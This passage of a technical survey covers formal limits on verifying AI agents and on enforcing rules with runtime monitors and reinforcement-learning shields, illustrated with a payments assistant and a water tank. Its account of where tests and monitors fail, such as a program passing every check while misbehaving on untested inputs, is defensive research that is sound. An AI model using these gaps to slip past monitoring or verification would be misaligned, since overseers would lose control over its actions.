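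Gumbau Mezquita objects that an agent under such a regime loses safe actions whose proofs are too long. The loss is real, but for some rules a designer can avoid it by rewriting the program. If a program never exceeds the cap, the designer can replace each of its direct transfers with pay. Since pay then never refuses a transfer, the new program behaves exactly like the old one, and the short induction proof covers it. Even G has a provably safe counterpart. The method works because a violation can happen only at one command, where a simple test detects it and a refusal does no harm. No such test exists for a rule against emailing personal data.

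### What a verifier can learn from tests

The second of Agarwal's barriers concerns verifiers that test a system's outputs on chosen inputs. In the main example, each classifier has a threshold θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. A verifier that tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 gets the same outputs from both, so if it is sound, meaning it never accepts a misaligned classifier, it must also reject the aligned one. Agarwal proves that a sound verifier with n tests can wrongly reject all the aligned classifiers in a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine tests that width is 0.05, which in this example covers almost every aligned classifier.

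A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 and will always be right. Agarwal's definition allows this because it gives the verifier the system itself as input, but the proof uses only the system's outputs on the tested inputs. The barrier therefore applies to testing and not to verifiers that analyse a system's parameters.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result for systems that change over time. If a verifier checks only a finite set of inputs for each new version, a system can pass every check even though every version misbehaves on some untested input. For example, version t might handle the inputs from 0 to t correctly and fail on all larger ones. A company that runs a growing test suite before each release faces this risk, but the result does not cover verifiers that read the code.

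The trilemma holds even without the second barrier. Agarwal cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. If they are right, no polynomial-time verifier can be both sound and complete for all such networks, though a particular network may still be easy to verify.

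Agarwal also tested a sound verifier on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was meant to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the output. The largest box it certified covered 49% of the region, and the bound for the whole region was 0.0002.

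This is weak evidence for the trilemma, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation. The network was correct on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may be false somewhere in the region, in which case the verifier was right not to certify it. The verifier also treated each region as a single box, and dividing a box into smaller ones usually gives tighter bounds.

### Finite memory

Turing-completeness requires unlimited memory, which no physical agent has. A language model with fixed parameters, fixed numerical precision and a fixed context window (the amount of text it can read at once) is a finite-state machine. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible full windows. If such a model always picks the most probable next token, it must eventually halt or enter a loop.

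Agarwal accepts this and applies the undecidability result only to idealised transformers. The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete each remove one of the limits of real transformers. Pérez and colleagues (2021) allow numbers of unlimited precision, while Li and Wang (2025) keep the precision fixed but let the context window grow.

Another way to remove the limit is to give the model external memory. The model then acts as the finite-state machine in a Turing machine. It reads one memory cell and decides what to write, where to move and which state to enter next, so it only has to reproduce a finite table correctly. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model could do this for a universal Turing machine without retraining. An agent that can save and reread files resembles this design, and it would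 be Turing-complete if its disk could grow without limit.

A real disk has some number n of bits, so the agent and its disk together have finitely many states, and safety is decidable in principle. A verifier lists the starting state, adds every state that can follow a listed state under any input, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The agent is unsafe if and only if some state on the list makes a forbidden transfer. But n bits allow up to 2ⁿ states. The table is based on a computer that lists 10¹⁸ states per second.

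| Memory | Possible states | Time to list them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | almost none |
| 80 bits (10 bytes) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 128 bits (16 bytes) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 1,000,000 bits (125 kilobytes) | about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ | about 3 × 10³⁰¹'⁰⁰⁴ years |

Melo and colleagues accept that finite memory makes every question decidable in theory, but they argue that designers should aim for about 2⁸⁰ steps, not 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Eighty bits of memory have 2⁸⁰ possible states but hold only ten letters of plain text, so an exhaustive search can cover only very small agents.

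A cleverer algorithm cannot be fast in every case either, if a standard conjecture holds. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Deciding whether a program with n bits of memory can ever make a forbidden transfer is PSPACE-hard, which means that every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. The proof is the halting reduction with a memory limit:

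1. Take any problem in PSPACE, a machine M that solves it, and an input x.
2. Write a program with just enough memory to simulate M on x.
3. Let the program transfer 101 to Anna if M's answer is yes.

A polynomial-time safety checker for such programs would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Most researchers think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. Gumbau Mezquita also arrives at PSPACE, starting from the logical language he thinks a specification for a self-improving system requires. He adds that if P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial time, which leaves open running times between polynomial and exponential.

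The checker needs much more time than the agent, but not much more memory. For a deterministic program that takes no input and uses n bits of memory, a checker can simulate the program in n bits and count its steps in another n bits. After 2ⁿ steps the program must have repeated a state, so if it has done no harm by then, it never will. In this case the checker needs only twice the program's memory plus a small overhead, whereas Melo and colleagues argue that checking a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which then needs a still larger one to check it.

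The program D, which ran its own verifier and did the opposite, causes no contradiction here because the verifier would not fit in D's memory.

A version of that construction still gives a limit on time. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a verifier that must determine whether a program halts within T steps. For every T, they construct a program that does not halt within T steps if the verifier is safe. A safe verifier that runs for slightly fewer than T steps must output "don't know" on this program, although anyone who trusts the verifier has a short proof that the program does not halt within T steps. So for some programs, a safe verifier can do little better than run for as long as the program itself.

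These are all worst cases. A large number of states makes exhaustive search impossible, but it doesn't prevent a proof. The proof for `pay` is equally short whether the agent has 80 bits of memory or a data centre's worth.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite memory doesn't help, because a safety certificate for a changing system should hold on whatever hardware the system runs on next. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any machine M, a logician can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run of M on a grid, with time along one side and the tape along the other. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence if and only if M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure if and only if M runs forever. No algorithm can therefore list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. Checking whether a sentence is true in one fixed finite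 structure is decidable, but checking whether it is true in all of them is Pi-1-complete.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about all sentences, just as Rice's theorem is about all programs, so it does not rule out a proof that one particular sentence is true in every finite structure. The proof for pay is an example, since it covers every memory size at once. A designer can also set a maximum hardware size, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

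### Self-modification

An agent that rewrites its own code seems harder to verify, because a proof about today's version may not apply to tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that turns the number of any program into the number of its next version. Let P be the set of functions that count as safe, and let φₓ be the function that program x computes. His persistence theorem is about the programs whose status stays the same after one modification:

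{x : φₓ is in P if and only if φ_Φ(x) is in P}.

He proves that this set is undecidable under three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their next versions also compute the same function.
- A program that never gives any answer counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under the first condition, whether a program keeps its status depends only on the function it computes. Under the second and third, some programs keep their status and others don't. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it keeps its status.

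The second condition excludes safety properties such as the payments cap, which a program can satisfy by doing nothing. This is easy to fix, because Rice's theorem requires only one function that keeps its status and one that doesn't. The first condition is more restrictive. Most software updates don't meet it, because the effect of editing a line of code usually depends on how the program is written.

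Gumbau Mezquita then draws two stronger conclusions. He claims that under these conditions, no algorithm can decide whether a program's next version will be safe, even if the present version is known to be safe. He also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. In his terms, such a system is no longer general.

Neither conclusion follows, and a small example contradicts both. Call a program safe if it gives an answer on input 0 and that answer is not 5. Let each modification add 1 to all of the program's answers. This satisfies all three conditions:

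- Programs with the same answers still have the same answers after the change.
- A program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe.
- A program that always answers 4 is safe, and its next version is unsafe.

The persistence theorem therefore applies. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will keep its status, because some programs may never return an answer. But a program known to be safe returns an answer on input 0, so we can run it and read the answer. The next version is safe unless that answer is 4. A program that always returns 6 will later return 7, then 8, then 9, and will never stop changing, but a one-line proof shows that every version is safe.

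With other kinds of modification, the question can remain undecidable even for programs that are safe now. Suppose a program simulates a machine M and then calls pay(Anna, 101), which blocks the payment. This program is safe. After an update replaces pay with an unrestricted transfer command, the program is safe if and only if M never halts. A designer who allows every update cannot predict all their effects, but the designer can choose which updates to allow, and the theorem does not rule out a safe choice.

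### Changes that must carry a proof

Proof-carrying code offers one way to choose updates. The agent proposes a new version of itself with a proof that the new version is safe, and a fixed checker outside the agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise, the old version keeps running. Every later version is safe if the first version is safe, the checker's theory is consistent, and the agent cannot install a version without going through the checker.

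Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if the designer allows only a small, fixed set of modifications. He is more sceptical of proofs attached to updates. He accepts that they prevent a new version from acting before anyone has checked it, because the system waits for the result, but he objects that nobody can guarantee that the check will succeed in general. Safety doesn't require that guarantee, because the checker rejects any update without a proof. If the rejected update was safe, the agent loses an improvement but stays safe.

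He also argues that AI systems cannot solve the problem by supervising one another, because any supervisor that can audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system and so needs its own supervisor, without end. A proof checker avoids this regress. The kernel's checker can confirm a proof about a program it could never have written, and it can stay the same while the programs change.

The regress returns in another form if the agent may replace the checker or build a successor that does its own checking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, study an agent that takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. To approve a successor that works in the same way, without predicting each of its actions, the agent would have to prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem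 (1955) rules this out. If a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if this theory proves S, then S is true", then it already proves S. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable in general. An agent that reasons in a stronger theory, such as T with the added axiom "T is consistent", can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can approve only a successor that reasons in a still weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical workarounds but consider the underlying problem only partly solved. A fixed checker outside the agent avoids the obstacle because the people who installed it decided to trust T, and the agent does not have to justify that decision.

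For agents built on large language models, the practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Further training changes billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove that the new parameters never lead to a harmful email. Engineers can prove safety when it depends on a part that does not change. If every transfer still has to go through the same pay command, the original proof of the cap holds however often they retrain or replace the model.

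## Which rules a runtime monitor can enforce

The check inside the `pay` command is a monitor, and every monitor runs the same short loop:

1. The agent proposes an action a. The actions that have already gone through form a prefix τ.
2. The monitor adds a to the end of τ, which gives the longer prefix τa.
3. It works out whether τa is a good prefix, meaning that at least one permitted trace begins with it.
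4. If so, the action goes through and τa becomes the current prefix. If not, the monitor blocks the action and the prefix is still τ.

A monitor rarely has to store the whole prefix. In the payments example, it can store Anna's total of 60 instead of her individual payments, because the next decision is the same after every history in which she has received 60.

### Why the agent's complexity drops out

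Step 3 concerns one finite sequence of actions, whereas a verifier has to decide something about every run of a program. Take the program P from the halting reduction, which silently simulates a machine M and transfers 101 to Anna if M halts. No verifier is right about every program of this kind, but the payments monitor enforces the rule on all of them. If M halts, P proposes the transfer and the monitor blocks it. If M never halts, P never proposes anything. The monitor therefore doesn't need to determine in advance whether M halts. Hamlen and colleagues describe this as enforcing an undecidable rule by waiting until a forbidden event is about to occur.

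If M runs forever, the agent computes forever and proposes nothing. Hamlen and colleagues represent this with a "skip" event, which appears in the trace whenever a step has no effect that matters to the rule. The trace is then an endless series of skips. Every prefix is good under the payments rule, so the monitor has nothing to block. Skips can also fill out the trace of a program that has finished, in which case the trace does not show whether the agent is still working.

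A monitor cannot make an idle agent act. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block everything the provider tries to do except deliver the service, but the provider can still do nothing and never deliver it.

How much monitoring slows a program depends on how often the monitor runs. Schneider notes that if every change in the program's memory counts as an event, the monitor has to run at each machine instruction, which could be very slow. If only requests to the operating system count, the monitor adds little delay, because the processor already interrupts the program at each request. The payments monitor runs only when the assistant proposes an email or a transfer, no matter how much the assistant computes in between.

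Engineers can also split a rule between several monitors. One might check the cap and another the revocation, and an action would go through only if both allowed it. The cap monitor must then wait for the other monitor's result before it raises Anna's total.

### Why halting monitors enforce only safety properties

Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor whose only response is to halt the program can enforce nothing but safety properties. His argument rests on three facts about such monitors:

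- A monitor observes a single run, so the rule has to classify each run on its own.
- The program may stop at any moment. If a prefix breaks the rule as it stands, the monitor must prevent it, even if later actions could have repaired the violation.
- When a monitor rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

If a runtime monitor can enforce a rule, then every run that breaks the rule has a finite prefix at which the monitor rejects it, and the monitor also rejects every other continuation of that prefix, so the rule is by definition a safety property.

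Suppose a rule requires every transfer to be eventually followed by a confirmation. If the monitor lets a transfer through, the program may stop before it sends the confirmation. To prevent this, the monitor would have to halt the program before its first transfer, even in runs where the confirmation would have followed. It would then enforce a stricter rule, "never make a transfer". Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule always enforces the original one too, but may reject runs that the original permits. To avoid counting such cases as enforcement, the theory usually requires a monitor to be transparent as well as sound, and we use "enforce" in that sense below.

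The theorem does not work in reverse, because some safety properties have no monitor.

### Prefixes that an algorithm can check

One obstacle is that no algorithm can check some safety properties. If all programs are numbered, the rule "transfer n to Ben only if program n halts" is a safety property, because a wrong transfer breaks it at once and nothing can repair it. But a monitor for this rule would have to solve the halting problem. Mahesh Viswanathan therefore added a condition that Schneider had left implicit, which is that an algorithm must be able to check every finite prefix of an execution.

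In 2006, Hamlen and colleagues used this condition to compare monitors with two other mechanisms, static analysis and program rewriting. Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. A monitor with access to the program's text can enforce these too, by running the analysis when the program loads. It can also enforce rules that no static analysis can decide, such as "never write to the first 512 cells of the disk".

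Static analysis still has practical advantages. It does not slow the program down, and it finds violations before the program runs. A monitor may halt a program partway through a long job, and someone then has to undo the work already done.

A rewriter changes the program before it runs. The new program must satisfy the rule, and if the old program already satisfied it, the two must behave equivalently. Replacing every direct transfer with `pay` is one such rewrite.

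Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that monitoring it cannot. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory that contains a secret file. An untrusted program may list the directory, but it must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor would have to compare the actual run with how the program would have run without the file. It could simulate the second run alongside the first, but equivalent runs may take different numbers of steps, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for the simulation to catch up. A rewriter only has to change the listing operation to leave out the secret file, without determining whether the original program would have broken the rule. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

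Rewriting cannot enforce every rule either. Hamlen and colleagues prove that if two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the rule "the program halts on at least one input", because such a rewriter could be used to decide which programs already obey it.

### A correction to Schneider's class

Viswanathan showed that the safety properties with checkable prefixes correspond exactly to the Pi-1 properties of programs. Hamlen and colleagues proved this again in their own model, but they also found that this class contains rules that no monitor can enforce.

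Some of these rules forbid the action a monitor would take to enforce them. For example, a rule might say that a program must not halt before it has sent a closing report. A monitor can easily check whether the execution so far includes the report. But if the program tries to halt without sending it, a monitor that can only halt programs cannot prevent the violation.

In other cases the monitor responds too late. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource, such as a printer, to one program at a time. Once a program announces that it has finished with the printer, the service may lend the printer to another program. The service cannot revoke a program's access or stop a program that still has access from using the printer. The rule is that a program must never use the printer after announcing that it has finished.

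A monitor could apply this rule in two ways. It could block the announcement if the program might use the printer again in any continuation of the run, or it could raise an alarm when the program actually does so. Both tests count the same programs as compliant. Membership in Viswanathan's class depends only on which programs comply, and the alarm needs only a finite prefix of the run, so the rule belongs to the class. But by the time the alarm is raised, another program may already be printing. Blocking the announcement would prevent this clash, but would require solving the halting problem.

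The correction applies the rule to the program and the monitor together. Under the new definition, a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is in Viswanathan's class and a rewriter can also enforce it, because a rewriter's output must obey the rule. Hamlen and colleagues prove that, for a suitable definition of equivalence, a monitor can catch every violation of such a rule in time without interfering with any compliant program.

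### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider's monitors either let an action through or halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful kind called an edit automaton, which can suppress the program's actions and insert its own. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken place, and release them once the whole series complies with the rule. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

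An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It holds back each payment the agent proposes until a confirmation arrives, then releases both. If none arrives, the payment never takes place, so the visible trace contains no unconfirmed payment.

This method can enforce any rule that Ligatti and colleagues call an infinite renewal property, provided that the rule permits the empty trace and an algorithm can check whether a finite trace complies. Under such a rule, an infinite trace complies if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. For example, if the rule requires a confirmation after each payment, the trace "pay, confirm, pay, confirm, ..." complies because each prefix that ends in a confirmation complies. If a payment is never confirmed, no prefix that includes it complies. The automaton outputs each complying prefix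 as soon as that prefix is complete, so it eventually outputs every action in a complying trace.

Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties. They are the only rules that an edit automaton can enforce without changing compliant traces, except in a special case where only one permitted continuation remains and the automaton can compute it.

A small change to the payments rule shows where the method fails. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and consider this trace:

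pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, ...

The trace complies because every payment is eventually confirmed. But after the first action, at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so no prefix from that point on complies. An automaton that holds actions back until a prefix complies would therefore hold them back forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with programs that open and close resources.

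### Actions that cannot be undone

Ray argues that agents with tools lose the advantage of edit automata because many of their actions are irreversible. In his model, the monitor must respond to each proposed action before the agent proposes the next. It may allow the action, block it or replace it with another. Blocking has no outside effect, and the agent can continue.

His Theorem 1 concerns rules that permit at least one trace. A monitor of this kind can enforce such a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor's type of machine can recognise the good prefixes. For monitors that can run any algorithm, the second condition is that some algorithm can recognise them. The theorem assumes that the monitor receives correct answers to any yes-or-no test in the rule, such as whether an email includes personal data.

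The rule has to be a safety property. Suppose it is not. Then there is a forbidden infinite trace x, every prefix of which is also the beginning of some permitted trace. If the agent proposes the actions of x in order, its proposals so far are always consistent with a permitted trace, so a transparent monitor has to allow each action. It therefore allows all of x, which breaks the rule. Ray shows that letting the monitor make random choices or replace actions does not help.

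Proposition 1 applies this to payments and confirmations. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor has to allow it, because a confirmation may follow. If the agent then does nothing, the payment remains unconfirmed and the monitor cannot recall it. Blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it.

The ban on delay contributes as much to the loss of power as irreversibility does, though Ray attributes the loss to irreversibility. A transfer becomes irreversible only when the bank receives it, so a payment system could keep it in a queue until the confirmation arrives. Ray's definition excludes this because it requires the actions that have gone through to match the agent's proposals at every step of a compliant run.

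A queue does not help when the agent needs an action's result before it can continue. The agent cannot write a confirmation that has to quote the bank's receipt number while the transfer is still in the queue. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for email, where a monitor cannot simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the message.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

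*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe. Clock ticks are only observable, as is a user's decision to revoke the payments assistant's access.

A rule can be enforceable even if it depends on events the monitor can observe but not control. Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can block every login until enough time has passed. The payments rule works the same way, because the violation would be the email or transfer after the revocation, which the monitor can block.

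Their second example is a deadline that requires a delivery within three time units after every request. Like the ten-step deadline for confirmations, this is a safety property. The table shows a run in which no delivery arrives.

| Event | Does the trace still comply? | Can the monitor prevent the event? |
|---|---|---|
| request | yes, a delivery may follow | yes |
| first tick | yes | no |
| second tick | yes | no |
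| third tick | yes, a delivery may still come before the next tick | no |
| fourth tick | no, the deadline has passed | no |

The violation happens at the fourth tick, and the monitor cannot stop the clock. Halting the program after the third tick would only prevent a delivery that might still have been on time. Blocking the request would avoid the violation, but it would also block requests the program would have met. Therefore, no monitor can enforce this rule both soundly and transparently.

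Schneider observed that a monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time measured in program steps but not one measured in seconds, because halting the program stops the step count but not the clock. In either case, a customer waiting for a delivery does not receive it if the program is halted.

Basin and colleagues also give exact conditions for a rule to be enforceable, assuming that an algorithm can tell which finite traces are possible:

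- Every possible trace that breaks the rule has a prefix that no continuation can repair and that ends in a controllable event.
- An algorithm can recognise the good prefixes.
- The rule permits the empty trace.

The deadline fails the first condition. In the trace "request, tick, tick, tick, tick", the only prefix that ends in a controllable event is "request", and a timely delivery could still follow it.

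A designer can sometimes use a stricter rule instead. Suppose the bank may add a fee of up to 2 after a transfer, and the cap of 100 includes fees. The monitor cannot block the fee, so if it allows a transfer of 99, the total may reach 101. A limit of 98 per transfer prevents this, but it also blocks some transfers that would have incurred no fee. A shield finds such limits by checking everything the environment might do afterward.

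Khoury and Hallé (2018) combine these models in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* by asking whether a monitor can block an action and whether it can also insert that action.

| Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | opening a file |
| yes | no | sending an email |
| no | yes | a delay before the system handles a request |
| no | no | a clock tick |

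In Schneider's model, the monitor can block any action but can't insert one. Ligatti and colleagues let it do both, while Basin and colleagues let it block some actions and only observe the rest. Khoury and Hallé prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the rule that permits every trace.

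If designers allow a monitor to add actions to compliant runs, it can enforce "every open file is eventually closed" by closing any files still open when the program is about to end, without blocking anything.

### Deciding whether a rule is enforceable

Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide whether some monitor can enforce a given regular rule, meaning a rule that a finite-state machine can recognise. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in PSPACE does.

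The check is difficult for nondeterministic machines, in which the same event may lead to several states. If each event leads to a single state, the check is easy. The tool looks for a reachable good state from which an event that the monitor cannot prevent leads to a violation. In the deadline example, that state is the one after the third tick.

Context-free rules need a finite-state machine with a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first removed. Basin and colleagues give the example of a system that must undo its actions in reverse order after a failure. After "A, B, fail", it must undo B and then A before it does anything else. The number of actions to undo has no limit, so a finite-state machine without a stack cannot recognise this rule. A monitor with a stack can enforce the rule if it can block every event. If it can observe failures but not block them,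 it cannot enforce the rule, because a second failure may occur after the system has undone B but before it has undone A, which the rule forbids.

No algorithm can decide for every context-free rule whether it is enforceable, even if the monitor can block every event. The proof turns any stack machine S into a rule that permits three kinds of trace:

- every infinite trace
- the empty trace
- every finite trace that S accepts

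Any finite trace can continue into an infinite trace that the rule permits, so a transparent monitor can never block anything. But a program may stop after any finite trace, so a monitor that blocks nothing is sound only if the rule permits every finite trace, which means that S accepts all of them except perhaps the empty one. A tool that decided enforceability would thus decide whether a stack machine accepts every finite trace, which is undecidable.

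The result concerns a tool that handles all context-free rules. A particular context-free rule may have a simple monitor, as the undo example shows.

### Rules about several runs

All the rules so far classify one run at a time, but rules about information flow do not. Suppose the payments assistant must not reveal to Ben whether the user has more than 10,000 in the bank. Compare two versions of the assistant, each of which sends Ben a one-word email:

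- Version A tosses a coin and sends "yes" or "no" accordingly.
- Version B sends "yes" if the balance is above 10,000 and "no" otherwise.

Version A reveals nothing, while version B reveals the answer every time. Yet every run of version B is also a possible run of version A, because the coin sometimes gives the right answer. A monitor that lets through every run of version A therefore lets through every run of version B. Version B leaks because its email depends on the balance, and a single run can't show that dependence.

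Schneider used this kind of argument to show that information-flow rules are not safety properties, or even sets of traces. He and Michael Clarkson later named such rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, rather than a single set like an ordinary rule, and a program obeys it if the set of all the program's possible runs is one of those sets. Ligatti and colleagues give another example, a rule that the encryption keys a program generates must be uniformly distributed across its runs, which can't be checked from a single key.

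Blocking can even create a leak. If a monitor blocked version A's email whenever the coin produced the wrong answer, every email that still reached Ben would be true. Blocking cannot create a violation of a safety property, because removing some of a compliant program's runs never makes the program violate the property.

In practice, monitors prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule about single runs. For example, Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file stops the program from passing on what it read, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. The alternative is to withhold the secret, as the rewriter does with the secret file. If the assistant never receives the balance, its emails can depend on the balance only through something else the assistant can observe, such as whether the bank accepts a transfer.

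## How a finite-state shield is computed

Finding the stricter limit for transfers with bank fees took a single subtraction. When an action's effects unfold over many steps, an algorithm can find such limits by working backwards from every possible violation. The algorithm produces a table of permitted actions, called a shield.

Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent has to try actions before it knows their effects, so it can do harm during training as well as afterwards.

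### The game between agent and environment

The algorithm needs two finite-state machines. One is a safety automaton, which reads the trace and enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks the rule. The other is a model of the environment, meaning everything the agent does not control. For each state and action, the model must list every state that might come next. It can leave out details that are irrelevant to the rule. It can also include outcomes that never occur, though this can make the shield stricter than necessary.

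The product game combines the two machines. Each of its states is a pair (q, m), with q from the automaton and m from the model. At each step, the agent picks an action a, the environment picks a next state m′ from the model's list, and the automaton reads both and moves to its own next state q′. The agent loses if q′ is the error state, and wins if the game continues forever without reaching it. The game treats the environment as an opponent, whether it is a rival robot or the weather, so that the shield allows for the worst outcome on the list.

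Let Post(s, a) be the set of all states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The algorithm starts with the set W₀ of all states except the error states. In each round, it removes the states in which every action might lead outside the current set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for at least one action a}.

The computation stops when a round removes no states. Game theorists call the remaining set W the winning region. In each state s of W, the shield permits exactly the actions a for which Post(s, a) ⊆ W.

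The algorithm always stops, because every round except the last removes at least one of finitely many states. The proof that the shield is correct has two parts:

- **The shield prevents every violation.** Because the last round removed nothing, every state in W has at least one permitted action, and a permitted action leads to another state in W whatever the environment does. A run that starts in W therefore stays there, and W contains no error state.
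- **The shield blocks only what it must.** From a state removed in round 1, the environment can force a violation in one step. From a state removed in round i, every action might lead to an error or to a state removed earlier, so by induction the environment can force a violation within i steps. If the shield permitted an action that might lead outside W, no later choice could be sure to prevent a violation.

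If the starting state is outside W, no shield exists for that rule and model.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the second property minimal interference. The interference is minimal relative to the worst case, since a blocked action might have turned out to be harmless.

### A tank with five levels

Suppose an agent controls the inflow valve of a water tank. The legal levels are 1 to 5. In each step, an open valve raises the level by 1 or 2, while a closed valve leaves it unchanged or lowers it by 1. The environment chooses between the two outcomes. To limit wear, the agent must keep a newly changed setting for one more step.

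The safety automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it is "free" or "held", meaning that the agent may not change it in the next step. That gives four combinations, and with five levels the product game has 20 legal states. In the state (2, closed, free), for example, the level is 2, the valve is closed, and the agent may open it.

The first round removes three states:

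- (4, open, held), because the valve must stay open and the level may rise to 6
- (5, open, held), because the level will rise to 6 or 7
- (1, closed, held), because the level may fall to 0

In the second round, the algorithm checks whether any other state now has no safe action. None does, so it stops with 17 states. In a held state, the agent can only keep the current setting. The table shows what the shield permits in the free states.

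| Level | Valve closed and free | Valve open and free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open it | leave it open |
| 2 | leave it closed | leave it open |
| 3 | leave it closed | leave it open or close it |
| 4 | leave it closed | close it |
| 5 | leave it closed | close it |

At level 2 with the valve closed and free, the shield forbids opening it, although the next level would be 3 or 4 and both are legal. If the level rises to 4, the valve must stay open for another step, which may raise the level to 6. A monitor that looks only one step ahead would allow this move. It would also let the agent open the valve at level 3 or close it at level 2, and either move can lead to a state where no legal action is safe.

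This shield leaves the agent a real choice in only one of the 17 states, because one step can change the level by 2 in a tank with five levels. The tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper holds 100 litres. Its level rises by at most 2 litres per second and falls by at most 1, and the agent must keep each new setting for three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above level 93, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 is the highest safe level, and keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, since 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 is the lowest. Between those limits, the agent can look for the settings that use the least energy.

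### What the computation costs

If every round checks all the states again, the running time can grow with the square of the game's size. A faster method counts the actions that are still safe in each state. When the algorithm removes a state, it finds the transitions leading into it, marks the actions they belong to as unsafe and lowers the counts. It then removes any state whose count reaches zero. The algorithm handles each transition only once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game graph, as Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Once the table of safe actions exists, each decision at runtime is a lookup.

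The game graph can be enormous, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten copies of the small tank have 20¹⁰ combined states, or about 10 trillion. If the tanks don't affect one another and the rule treats each one separately, ten shields with 17 states each are enough, but this wouldn't work if the tanks shared a water supply. Designers can also drop variables that don't matter for safety. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and warn that real applications may need far more.

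The safety automaton can also be large. Engineers often write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. One part of the rule for the 100-litre tank is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The formula requires that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for two more steps. Alshiekh and colleagues translate such formulas into automata using a method that Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi published in 2001.

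A short formula can produce a large automaton. For example, the rule that every alarm requires an inspection exactly n steps later can be written with only n copies of X, but its automaton must track which of the last n steps had an alarm, which takes about 2ⁿ states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially, to roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. The complete product game for the 100-litre tank rule has only 602 states, including one for errors and one for observations that contradict the model.

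### Shields before and after the agent's choice

An engineer can place a shield before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one. A post-shield lets the agent pick any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call the two arrangements "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding.

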